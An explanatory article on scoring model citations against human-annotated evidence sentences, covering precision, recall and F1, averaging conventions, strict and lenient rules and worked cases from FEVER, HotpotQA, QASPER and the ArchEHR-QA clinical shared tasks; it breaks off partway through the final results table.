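# Scoring Model Citations Against Human-Annotated Evidence Sentences in Long-Form Question Answering

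## What is measured when a model's citations are compared with human-marked evidence?

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open-ended question in several sentences or a paragraph. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets and metrics, gives the example "How does my car engine work?", which no system could answer well by copying a phrase from a source. The survey lists only one long-form dataset for open-domain questions, ELI5, which has 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Its answers average 6.6 sentences, or 130 words, according to *ELI5* (2019). The usual metrics for such answers count the words they share with a reference answer. This gives some idea of whether an answer resembles a good one, but doesn't show where its statements came from.

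Inline citations address the second problem. The model puts a marker such as [5] directly after a claim to point to a source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with references to evidence and finds inline citations in 62% of them. The evidence unit, meaning the size of text that a marker points to, is a whole document in 43% of the papers and a paragraph in 40%. Only 12% cite single sentences, though that share has been growing.

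Sentence-level citations are easy to check because the reader has to look at only one sentence, not a whole article. They also let people decide in advance what a good answer should cite. After the source's sentences are numbered, annotators read the question and mark the sentences that matter for answering it. Each numbered sentence that an answer can cite is an evidence sentence, and the ones the annotators marked form the gold set. The score comes from comparing the sentence numbers cited in the answer with those in the gold set, and does not depend on the answer's wording.

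### Precision, recall and F1

Let $C$ be the set of evidence sentences that an answer cites, $G$ the gold set, and $|C \cap G|$ the number of sentences in both. Citation precision is the share of the cited sentences that are in the gold set. Citation recall is the share of the gold set that the answer cites. Citation F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|} \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|C \cap G|}{|C|+|G|}$$

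Suppose the annotators marked sentences 2, 5, 9 and 10, and an answer cites 2, 5 and 7. Two of its three citations are marked sentences, so precision is 2/3, or about 0.67. The answer cites two of the four marked sentences, so recall is 0.50. F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. This matters because a model can raise recall just by citing more sentences. If annotators marked 4 of a source's 20 sentences as evidence and the answer cites all 20, recall is 1 and precision is 4/20, or 0.20. The ordinary average is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

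A near miss gets no partial credit. Even if sentence 7 repeated the content of sentence 9, citing 7 instead of 9 would still count as two errors, a wrong citation and a missing one.

### Two quantities with the same name

Gold matching compares a model's citations with a gold set. The other common approach, support judging, needs no gold set because a person or a model judges whether the cited text supports the claim. Researchers report "citation precision" and "citation recall" under both approaches, but the terms refer to different quantities, so a citation recall of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing the denominator. Under gold matching, recall is the share of the marked evidence that the answer cites. Under support judging, it is usually the share of the answer's statements that their citations support. An answer consisting of one well-supported sentence can therefore have perfect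 recall under support judging while leaving out most of the evidence that annotators marked.

### From marked evidence to cited answers

Gold matching, now used to score answers with citations, comes from earlier datasets in which a system had to select evidence as a separate task, alongside giving a verdict or a short answer.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact-checking dataset with human-marked evidence. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators classified each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia, and for the first two classes they recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. A system's evidence score was the F1 of its chosen sentences against the recorded ones. The best baseline system reached 50.91% accuracy on verdicts alone, and 31.87% when a "supported"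 or "refuted" verdict counted only if the system had also found correct evidence.

Thorne and colleagues also checked how complete the marking was. For 1% of the data, they asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence, with no suggested time limit. Measured against that fuller set, the regular annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so nearly everything they marked was good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of the set. Most of the low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mainly film credits. A system that chose one of the missed sentences would lose precision even though the sentence was valid evidence. Thorne and colleagues acknowledged this, defended the score as useful during development, and recommended that people review the apparent errors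 when a more reliable evaluation is needed.

In the same year, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to question answering. Crowd workers saw a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences they had used to answer it. One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the group's album came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five sentences across the two paragraphs as necessary to reach it. The dataset has 112,779 such examples.

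Yang and colleagues compared the sentences a system chose as evidence with the human-marked ones, using F1 and exact match, which gives credit only when the two sets are identical. When the two relevant paragraphs were mixed with eight irrelevant ones, their baseline model scored 66.6 on F1 but only 22.2 on exact match. They also introduced a joint score, which multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. A system therefore scores badly if either its answer or its evidence is poor. The crowd workers agreed with each other less about the evidence than about the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing evidence may be more subjective.

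QASPER moved to longer documents and a larger evidence unit. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, collected 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about natural language processing. The people who wrote the questions had read only the title and abstract. Others then answered from the full paper and selected the minimal set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contained the answer. Because several sets could qualify, the instructions told them to prefer text to figures and tables, and to choose the earliest paragraph that answered the question adequately. A system that picks the later of two equally good paragraphs can therefore lose points. This problem is somewhat smaller when several people marked evidence for the same question, because the score uses whichever set best fits the system's choice.

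Dasigi and colleagues scored their annotators against one another by the same rules and got an evidence F1 of 71.6. They call this a lower bound on human performance, partly because each annotator had fewer reference sets to match than a system would. On a dataset like this one, a score around 70 may be about as much agreement as two careful readers have with each other, so judging it against a target of 100 would be misleading.

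In these three datasets, the evidence is a list that accompanies a verdict or a short answer, whereas a cited long-form answer attaches each piece of evidence to a particular statement. An early example is GopherCite, from 2022. Its developers trained it to answer with inline citations backed by verbatim quotes from documents it had retrieved. Among the studies that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, the number using inline citations rose from 11 in 2023 to 67 in 2024, and the number evaluating whether the output cited the appropriate evidence rose from 5 to 30.

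Gold matching did not become the standard way to score these answers. Schreieder and colleagues counted how often studies reused each metric, in a literature search that ended in February 2025:

| Metric | Gold matching | Support judging by an entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 6 studies | 33 studies |
| Citation recall | 6 studies | 33 studies |
| Citation F1 | 5 studies | 16 studies |

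An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Gold matching is probably less common than judging support because it requires a dataset in which people have already marked the evidence, and most question-answering datasets have no such marks. Where the marks exist, Schreieder and colleagues recommend comparing citations with them, either instead of judging support or in addition to it.

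### ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA, a benchmark of patients' questions about their time in hospital, is one dataset with human-marked evidence. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) built it at the US National Library of Medicine and describe it in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*. The questions come from posts on a public health forum, and the evidence comes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of de-identified hospital records. No public resource contained both a patient's question and the same patient's record, so Soni and Demner-Fushman searched for notes that could plausibly answer each post, chose among them by hand, and lightly edited the posts to fit the notes.

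Each case has the patient's question, a short version of it as a clinician would put it, and an excerpt from the note with numbered sentences. Each sentence is labeled essential, supplementary, or not relevant. An answer must cite essential sentences, may cite supplementary ones for extra support, and should not cite those that are not relevant. The average excerpt has 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. The benchmark reports a strict score, which includes only essential sentences in the gold set, and a lenient score, which also includes supplementary ones. Each case also has a clinician's answer of roughly 75 words, with its own citations to the note.

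The dataset paper covers 134 cases. The current release, documented in *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), has 167 and stores each clinician's answer sentence by sentence, with the citations for each sentence. The benchmark was used in a 2025 shared task, a public competition in which 29 teams submitted 75 systems that wrote cited answers. The 2026 edition split the work into four subtasks. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), systems must find the minimal set of evidence sentences for a question in one subtask, and identify which note sentences support each sentence of the clinician's answer in another. The cases in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, which compares automatic scores with human ratings, also come from this dataset.

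### The ERCP case

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) includes one full case that is short enough to work through by hand. A patient with severe abdominal pain spent 15 days in intensive care. The doctors found sludge in the common bile duct, prescribed a medicine for it, and then advised an ERCP (endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography), a procedure that passes a scope through the mouth to reach and treat the bile ducts. The patient asks whether the medicine would have flushed out the sludge and whether ERCP was the only cure. The clinician's version of the question is why the doctors recommended ERCP over continuing with medication.

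The note excerpt has eight sentences, paraphrased here:

| Sentence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | During the ERCP the doctors used a temporary pancreatic stent to gain access, and placed a stent in the bile duct to drain a blockage of stones and sludge. | Essential |
| 2 | The patient's blood was clotting too slowly, so they did not cut the duct's muscular opening or remove any stones. | Supplementary |
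| 3 | Pus was draining from the duct, and the advice was at least another week of the intravenous antibiotic Zosyn. | Not relevant |
| 4 | The doctors stopped a different antibiotic, vancomycin. | Not relevant |
| 5 | On the fourth day in hospital the patient went back for another ERCP, because liver tests and bilirubin were still rising. | Essential |
| 6 | The second ERCP showed that sludge and stones had blocked the stent. | Essential |
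| 7 | Clotting was now normal, so the doctors safely cut the opening and took out several stones along with the stent. | Essential |
| 8 | A final X-ray of the ducts showed no remaining obstructions. | Supplementary |

The forum post and the hospital note do not fully match. The patient's medicine for the sludge does not appear in the excerpt, and no sentence compares ERCP with medication. The essential sentences are those a reader could use to piece together an explanation.

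Soni and colleagues print two answers to the question, one by the clinician and one by a sample system:

| Answer sentence | Content | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician, 1 | The doctors recommended ERCP in order to place a stent in the bile duct. | 1 |
| Clinician, 2 | The stent was there to drain a blockage of stones and sludge. | 1 |
| Clinician, 3 | Liver function did not improve, so the patient needed a second ERCP. | 5 |
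| Clinician, 4 | The second ERCP showed that stones and sludge had blocked the first stent. | 6 |
| Clinician, 5 | The doctors cut the opening of the duct and removed the stones and the stent. | 7 |
| System, 1 | Medication alone might not clear a blockage of stones and sludge. | 1 |
| System, 2 | ERCP let the doctors see the ducts, place a stent, and later remove the stones and sludge. | 1, 7, 8 |
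| System, 3 | Medication such as Zosyn helped to control infection but could not flush out the sludge and stones. | 3 |

The system's last sentence cites note sentence 3, which reports the Zosyn treatment. The citation supports part of the claim, so a judge of support might give it some credit. But the annotators labeled sentence 3 as one that an answer should not cite. Their labels record how much each note sentence matters for the patient's question, and they assigned them before this system wrote its answer, without regard to what it would say.

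## How are precision, recall and F1 calculated for a whole answer?

An output-level score pools all the citations in an answer into one set. It makes no difference which answer sentence a citation belongs to, or how often the answer cites the same evidence sentence. For a single question, the calculation has four steps:

1. Extract the sentence numbers from the citation markers. "[1,7,8]" gives 1, 7 and 8.
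2. Discard any number that doesn't exist in the source, such as 12 in a note of eight sentences.
3. Combine the remaining numbers from all the answer sentences into one set, $C$, which holds each number only once.
4. Count the numbers that are in both $C$ and the gold set, $G$, and calculate precision, recall and F1 as before.

In the ERCP case, the sample system's three answer sentences cite 1; 1, 7 and 8; and 3. Counting each cited sentence once, $C$ is {1, 3, 7, 8}. The essential sentences are {1, 5, 6, 7}. Sentences 1 and 7 are in both sets, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.5. The clinician's five answer sentences cite 1, 1, 5, 6 and 7, which gives the same set as the essential sentences, so all three scores are 1.

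Step 2 requires a choice about how to treat citations to sentences that don't exist. If the system had also cited a nonexistent sentence 12, discarding the number would leave F1 at 0.5, but counting it as a wrong citation would lower precision to 2/5 and F1 to 0.44. Teams often clean up such errors before scoring. The system in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* drops invalid numbers and duplicates from its output. Soni and colleagues prompted their baseline model again, up to five times, when it cited a nonexistent sentence. This is reasonable in a working system, but the published score then doesn't show how often a model made up a sentence number, so anyone who wants that figure has to count it separately.

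Answer sentences with no citations add nothing to $C$, so they don't affect the score. According to the 2025 competition's task page, BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025*, an answer sentence could cite one note sentence, several or none, and the evaluation might ignore unsupported answer sentences. The page has another sample answer to the ERCP question, with six sentences. The middle four cite note sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7, and the first and last cite nothing. This answer gets a perfect score against the labels that Soni and colleagues later published, even though the claim in its first sentence, that medication can sometimes help with bile duct sludge, appears nowhere in the note.

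### Averaging over many questions

A benchmark has to combine the results of many questions into one number. A macro average calculates a score for each question and takes the mean. A micro average adds up the counts for all the questions first, and then calculates one score from the totals. Here is an example with one easy question and one hard one:

| | Gold sentences | Cited | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
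|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Macro average | | | | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Micro average | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The two averages differ by 21 points on the same citations. With $i$ standing for a question, the micro average is

$$F_1^{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_i |C_i \cap G_i|}{\sum_i \left(|C_i| + |G_i|\right)}$$

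which is a weighted mean of the questions' own F1 scores. Each question's weight is its number of cited sentences plus its number of gold sentences. Question B has a weight of 15 and question A a weight of 4, so the micro average is much closer to B's score.

ArchEHR-QA reports both micro and macro F1 and ranks systems by micro F1. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested ten baseline configurations in their preprint, *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, and macro F1 on essential sentences was higher than micro F1 in nine of them. They take this as a sign of consistent performance across cases. More specifically, it suggests that the models did worse on questions with more evidence to cite, because those questions count for more in micro F1. Systems with the same micro F1 can also differ in macro F1. When Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, two open-weight models,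 wrote their answers first and added citations afterwards, both had a micro F1 of 47.7, but their macro scores were 51.2 and 52.6.

ArchEHR-QA calculates macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of individual cases. Taking the harmonic mean of the published macro precision and recall will therefore often give the wrong number. For the official baseline, macro precision is 74.2 and macro recall is 38.6. Their harmonic mean is 50.8, but the reported macro F1 is 47.3.

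Macro averages also need a convention for empty sets. If an answer has no citations, precision is 0/0, and if a question has no gold evidence, recall is 0/0. F1 has the denominator $|C|+|G|$, so it is 0 when only one of the two sets is empty and undefined only when both are, that is, when there was nothing to cite and the answer cited nothing. An evaluator can score such a question as 1, score it as 0, or leave it out. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 questions have no gold evidence. If a system correctly cites nothing on those ten and has an F1 of 0.5 on each of the rest, its macro F1 is 0.55, 0.45 or 0.50, depending on the convention.

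Micro averaging hardly needs a convention for empty sets. An uncited answer adds its gold sentences to the denominator of recall, a question without gold evidence adds any citations to the denominator of precision, and a question with neither citations nor gold evidence adds nothing to either denominator. Soni and colleagues do not give a convention, but they rank by micro F1, so the ranking would not depend on one.

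### Strict and lenient scoring

The ERCP scores above are strict, so the sample system's citation of sentence 8, an optional supplementary sentence, counts as an error. The 2025 version of lenient scoring could lower a system's score, even though lenient scoring is meant to be more forgiving.

Under the 2025 rule, supplementary sentences join the gold set for both precision and recall. In the ERCP case, this adds sentences 2 and 8, so the gold set grows from four sentences to six. The sample system cited 8, so three of its four citations are now correct. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The clinician cited all four original gold sentences but left out 2 and 8, which were optional. Precision is still 1, but recall falls to 4/6 and F1 drops from 1 to 0.8.

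A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose an answer cites $c$ sentences, of which $a$ are essential and $s$ are supplementary, and the note has $e$ essential and $u$ supplementary sentences in total. Strict F1 is $2a/(c+e)$ and lenient F1 is $2(a+s)/(c+e+u)$. The lenient score is lower exactly when

$$\frac{s}{u} < \frac{a}{c+e} = \frac{F_1^{\text{strict}}}{2}$$

In other words, a system loses by the change if the share of supplementary sentences it cites is smaller than half its strict F1.

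This happened to the official 2025 baseline, for which Soni and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 without any examples. It scored 43.7 on strict F1 and 35.9 on lenient F1. The published percentages imply that it cited about 331 sentences over the 100 test questions, of which about 216 were essential and 61 supplementary. Those 61 are 11% of the supplementary sentences in the test set, well below half of the strict F1 score. Under lenient scoring, precision therefore rose from 65.3 to 83.7, while recall fell from 32.8 to 22.9. Seven of the 24 submissions in the results table also scored lower on lenient F1 than on strict F1.

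Soni and Demner-Fushman saw the same drop in their own experiments and concluded that models were good at finding the most important information but poor at capturing supporting details. They may be right, but the drop is weak evidence for this because answers were limited to 75 words, and there was no reason for a system that followed the labels to use any of them on optional evidence.

### The lenient rule in 2026

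The rule seems to have changed for Subtask 2 of the 2026 competition, evidence identification, in which a system returns a list of sentence numbers without writing an answer. The call for participation, CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, asks for a minimal set of sentences, and penalizing systems for omitting supplementary sentences would fit badly with that.

The scores are better evidence. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) lists strict and lenient results for the top six teams, and each team's recall is the same under both, which would be very unlikely if supplementary sentences still enlarged the set to be recalled. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Hosen, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seventh-placed team's precision rose from 58.4 under strict scoring to 75.7 under lenient scoring, and its F1 from 60.2 to 68.3. Those figures imply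 a lenient recall of about 62.2, almost the same as the team's strict recall of 62.1.

It remains to work out what happens to a supplementary sentence that a system does cite. The scorer could count it as correct, or it could remove it from the calculation. The development results in Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, fit only the second option. Their strict precision of 55.62 and recall of 81.82 correspond to 178 predicted sentences, of which 99 were among the 121 essential ones. The lenient precision is 62.66. No whole number of correct sentences out of 178 gives that percentage, but 99 out of 158 does, so the scorer apparently took 20 supplementary sentences out of the denominator. With $E$ for the essential sentences and $S$ for the supplementary ones, the 2026 rule would be

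$$P_{\text{lenient}} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C \setminus S|} \qquad R_{\text{lenient}} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}$$

where $C \setminus S$ means the cited sentences that are not supplementary. This is an inference from published scores. The current dataset page by Soni and Demner-Fushman, which serves as a record of the 2025 competition, still has the older definition.

Under the newer rule, citing a supplementary sentence does not change the score, which matches the meaning of the label. The sample ERCP answer has a precision of 2/3, because sentence 8 does not count, and an F1 of 0.57. The clinician's answer scores 1. Lenient F1 can no longer fall below strict F1, and for the top six teams it was 7.5 to 10.8 points higher. Lenient scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, despite the shared name.

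The gap between the two precisions also roughly shows what kinds of errors a system makes. Based on the figures Hosen and colleagues report, about 58% of the sentences their system chose were essential, 23% supplementary and 19% not relevant. So more than half of the sentences that strict scoring counts as errors were supplementary, which an answer is allowed to cite. Hosen and colleagues had designed the system to favor recall and expected it to pick up such useful background.

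### What citing every sentence would earn

BioNLP set no limit on the number of note sentences an answer could cite, so a system could have cited all of them. Its recall would be 1, and its precision would be $p$, the share of sentences that are in the gold set. F1 would then be

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For the ERCP note this is surprisingly high:

| Answer | Cites | Strict F1 | Lenient F1, 2025 rule | Lenient F1, 2026 rule |
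|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sample system | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Every sentence | 1 to 8 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Citing every sentence scores higher than the sample system under all three rules, and higher than the clinician under the 2025 lenient rule. But half of the sentences in this short excerpt are essential, about twice the usual share.

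Across the 2025 test set, 25.3% of the sentences are essential and 46.6% are essential or supplementary. A system that cited every sentence would therefore have a micro F1 of about 40 under strict scoring and 64 under lenient scoring. Nobody submitted such a system, and both scores are calculated from published averages. Of the 24 actual submissions, 19 have a lenient F1 below 64, but only five have a strict F1 below 40. The 2025 lenient score was thus poor at distinguishing a careful system from one that cites everything, and the organizers were right to rank by the strict score. Under the 2026 lenient rule, citing everything on the same test set would score about 49.

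Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tested methods that run on a single notebook computer and compared them with a baseline that labels every sentence as relevant. On the development set of 20 cases, the baseline had a precision of 28.27, a recall of 100 and a strict F1 of 44.08, which matches the formula. Most of their methods did only slightly better. One of their trained classifiers had the same three scores as the baseline, presumably because it had learned to label every sentence as relevant.

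Yurt and colleagues conclude that the dataset implicitly rewards high recall. Some of this comes from F1 itself. By the same algebra as before, adding a batch of citations raises F1 whenever the share of correct citations in the batch is more than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.6 should therefore cite any sentence that has a better than 30% chance of being in the gold set, even though most citations near that threshold will be wrong.

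For example, the Yale team's development results compare two ways of combining several models' choices. Keeping only sentences chosen by a majority of runs gave an F1 of 53.40, while keeping every sentence chosen by any run gave 64.17. These scores correspond to 70 predicted sentences with 51 correct, and 119 with 77 correct. About half of the additional 49 were correct, well above the 27% needed to raise F1. A further configuration added another 60 sentences, of which a net 21 were correct. F1 still rose to 65.33, although nearly two in three of these additions were wrong.

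This is sensible for a competition entry. A patient or clinician who checks citations by hand might prefer the majority vote, since 73% of the sentences it selected were essential, compared with 55% in the highest-scoring configuration. F1 doesn't account for this preference because it weights precision and recall equally, however much trouble a wrong citation causes the reader.

### Exact match

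Exact match, the all-or-nothing score from HotpotQA, is the strictest output-level score. In the ERCP case, the clinician's answer gets 1 and the other two rows of the table get 0. A system that cites every sentence gets 0 unless all of them are in the gold set.

Exact match lets one borderline sentence decide the result. The average note in the 2025 test set has 26 sentences. If a system judged each of them correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right on only about 26% of the questions. Exact match would give this system a low score, although it would be far better than anything in the competition. Exact match, which ArchEHR-QA does not use, is therefore more suitable for short lists of evidence, like those in HotpotQA, than for hospital notes with six or seven essential sentences each.

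MCiteBench, a benchmark that asks models to cite text, figures and tables from academic papers, reports both kinds of score. Its Source F1 is the F1 between the cited and gold evidence, and its Source Exact Match requires the two to be the same. The 2026 edition of LongEval, an evaluation campaign for search systems, also uses the F1 formula, as do tests of conversational memory, where the evidence is earlier messages instead of sentences in a document.

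### Scores in 2025 and 2026

These are the best strict micro scores from both years, with the score for citing every sentence as a reference point:

| Test set | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, cited answers | LAMAR | 49.6 | 72.0 | 58.8 |
| | unibuc-sd | 53.0 | 65.2 | 58.4 |
| | FK | 59.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| | Official baseline | 65.3 | 32.8 | 43.7 |
| | Every sentence (calculated) | 25.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
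| 2026, evidence lists | Neural1.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| | OptiMed | 56.7 | 71.3 | 63.2 |
| | UIC-AIHealth4All | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 |
| | Every sentence (calculated) | 28.6 | 100 | 44.5 |

The 2025 figures use labels that the organizers revised after the competition; on the preliminary labels, a different team had the best strict F1, at 60.5. The official baseline has the highest precision of any system that year, including those not shown here, but its F1 is only about three points above what citing every sentence would have earned. The leading teams did better because they found about twice as much of the essential evidence, though they also made more wrong citations.

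The 28.6% in the last row is also a calculation, 457 essential sentences divided by 1,596 sentences in total. Yurt and colleagues give 1,596 as the size of the 2026 test set, and the recall and precision figures that they and Arvan and colleagues report all fit a total of 457 essential sentences. By this calculation, a trained classifier that Yurt and colleagues submitted, with an F1 of 44.43, did no better than citing every sentence would have. Their other submission, which ranked sentences by their similarity to the question and kept those above a threshold, had an F1 of 51.61.

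The best score rose by five points from 2025 to 2026, but the task and test set also changed, so the rise isn't a reliable measure of progress. In 2025 the citations were part of a written answer of at most 75 words, while in 2026 the systems only had to list sentences. The 2026 test set has 47 new cases, with longer notes averaging 34 sentences. Citing every sentence scores about four points higher on this set than on the 2025 one, so much of the rise could come from high scores being easier to get.

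The winning 2026 team searched automatically for the prompt that gave the highest F1 on essential sentences, ran GPT-4.1 five times on each case, and kept the sentences chosen in at least three runs. Arvan and colleagues, who came third, had the model write candidate answers before selecting evidence, reasoning that it is easier to identify the sentences an answer relies on than to judge relevance without one. They also combined seven configurations by majority vote, which scored 3.2 points higher than their best single submission. Answering first also worked best for all three models in earlier experiments by Soni and Demner-Fushman. Llama 4 had a strict F1 of 51.8 when it wrote the answer before adding citations, 50.0 when it did both together, and 42.2 when it could use only sentences selected beforehand by their similarity to the question.

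With so few cases, small differences in rank mean little. In 2026, the first-place team scored 0.8 points higher than the third-place team, a difference of about three correct sentences out of 457, with nearly the same number of citations. Macro averaging doesn't change the order of the top six, but the third-place team drops to sixth on lenient micro F1.

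## How is each answer sentence scored, and is that always stricter?

A sentence-level score counts links, which are pairs of an answer sentence and an evidence sentence it cites. Unlike an output-level score, it therefore depends on which answer sentence carries each citation. In the ERCP case, the clinician's citations (1, 1, 5, 6 and 7) make five links but involve only four different evidence sentences. If a system cites note sentence 1 for the first answer sentence and nothing for the second, it misses a link, but its output-level score is the same as if it had cited sentence 1 for both.

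For answer sentence $j$, let $C_j$ be the evidence sentences that it cites and $G_j$ the ones that it should cite. The pooled sentence-level score adds up the links of all answer sentences before dividing:

$$P = \frac{\sum_j |C_j \cap G_j|}{\sum_j |C_j|} \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j |C_j \cap G_j|}{\sum_j |G_j|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\sum_j |C_j \cap G_j|}{\sum_j \left(|C_j| + |G_j|\right)}$$

This is the micro average again, with answer sentences in place of questions. For a whole benchmark, the sums run over every answer sentence of every question. The alternative is to calculate F1 for each answer sentence and take the mean over the answer's $m$ sentences:

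$$\bar{F}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{2\,|C_j \cap G_j|}{|C_j| + |G_j|}$$

The mean gives each answer sentence the same weight, while the pooled score gives more weight to sentences with many citations. AL-Smadi (2026), in *QU-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, includes a development case about a cardiac catheterization in which the clinician's four answer sentences have three, one, one and two gold citations. A system that cited all the correct evidence for the first sentence and nothing else would have a pooled F1 of 0.60 and a mean F1 of 0.25.

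### Answer sentences that need no evidence

Some answer sentences have no gold citations. In another case that AL-Smadi prints, a patient asks how a migraine can make the head spin. Four of the six sentences in the clinician's answer report tests, a new medicine and advice from the note. The other two cite nothing because they explain that migraines can cause vertigo and dizziness, which is general medical knowledge. In order, the gold citations for the six sentences are 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; none; none; and 9.

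Suppose a system gets everything right except that it leaves out note sentence 4. It correctly cites nothing for the two general sentences. For those two, F1 is 0/0, so the mean needs a convention, just as a macro average over questions does. Now suppose the system also attaches note sentence 9, which is about avoiding caffeine and sleeping regularly, to the claim that migraines can cause dizziness. The table shows the scores before and after this mistake:

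| Scoring method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence level, pooled | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Sentence level, mean, 0/0 counts as 1 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Sentence level, mean, 0/0 counts as 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Sentence level, mean, leaving out 0/0 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Sentence level, mean, leaving out every sentence with no gold citation | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Output level | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Under two of the conventions, the mistake doesn't show up in the score. Counting 0/0 as 0 also lowers the system's score for correctly citing nothing. Counting it as 1 is probably the best choice for a mean, though an answer full of uncited general statements would then easily raise the average. The pooled score avoids this problem, and the mistake lowers its precision.

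The output-level score does not reflect the mistake because the answer already cites note sentence 9 elsewhere. A model could attach a citation to an unsupported claim without lowering that score, as long as the evidence sentence was in the gold set and the model had already cited it.

### A model writes different sentences

Gold links belong to a particular answer. A clinician wrote five sentences about the ERCP, and the gold links mark which note sentences support each one. The sample system wrote three sentences. Its first, that medication alone might not clear the blockage, has no counterpart in the clinician's answer. Its second, about seeing the ducts, placing a stent and later removing the stones, overlaps with the clinician's first, second and fifth. The system's sentences therefore have no $G_j$, and the formulas above do not apply to them directly. The gold set for the whole question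 avoids this problem because it depends only on the question and the note.

Evaluators can get round the problem in three ways, each with its own cost.

An evaluator can **fix the answer**, giving every system the same reference answer and asking only for the citations. The gold links then fit exactly, and people have to create them only once. But the system is citing evidence for sentences it didn't write, which may be easier to support than its own. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which their model, writing its own answer, correctly identified a patient's cirrhosis but invented two complications. A test with fixed answers can't show what citations the model would have attached to those inventions. Hosen and colleagues note that in real use, a system would align its own generated answer with the evidence.

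Annotators can read the model's answer and mark the evidence that each sentence should cite. This tests the model's actual output, but the labels can't be reused for another answer, even one from the same model. For the 75 systems in the 2025 competition, with 100 test cases each and about 4.7 sentences per answer, annotators would have had to align some 35,000 sentences. Soni and colleagues found even a general manual review of the submissions unfeasible before their results were due, and planned to assess each team's top submissions later.

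An evaluator can check each sentence's citations against the gold set for the whole question without any new labels. In the sample system's answer, the citation in the first sentence is in the gold set, two of the three in the second sentence are, and the one in the third is not. Pooled precision is 3/5, and the evaluator can see that the problem lies mainly in the sentence about Zosyn. However, the check only shows that a citation is relevant to the question, not that it belongs to that sentence, so shuffling the citations within an answer wouldn't change the pooled precision. Recall for single sentences isn't meaningful either, because no sentence should have to cite all the evidence for the question. Each of the clinician's own sentences would have a recall of only 1/4.

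### ArchEHR-QA 2026 Subtask 4

The 2026 competition took the first route. In Subtask 4, evidence alignment, a system receives the patient's question, the clinician's version of it, the numbered note excerpt and the clinician's answer, split into numbered sentences. For each answer sentence, it returns a possibly empty list of note sentences. The score is the pooled F1 over all links in the test set. According to the schedule in the call for participation, ArchEHR-QA released the test cases for this subtask on the day that submissions for answer generation closed, presumably because releasing them earlier would have revealed the clinicians' answers to systems in that task.

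The test set has 147 cases, the 100 test cases from 2025 plus the 47 new ones. Published scores imply that it has 1,220 gold links, or about 8.3 per case and 1.8 per answer sentence. With that total, the recall figures for five submissions by Yurt and colleagues and AL-Smadi all correspond to whole numbers of links, and the precision figures fit these numbers too.

These are the results for the top five teams and some lower-scoring systems, with a calculated reference point in the last row:

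| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIT.UA-AAUBS | 88.0 | 75.9 | 81.5 |
| WisPerMed | 86.9 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 83.3 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| OptiMed | 80.7 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
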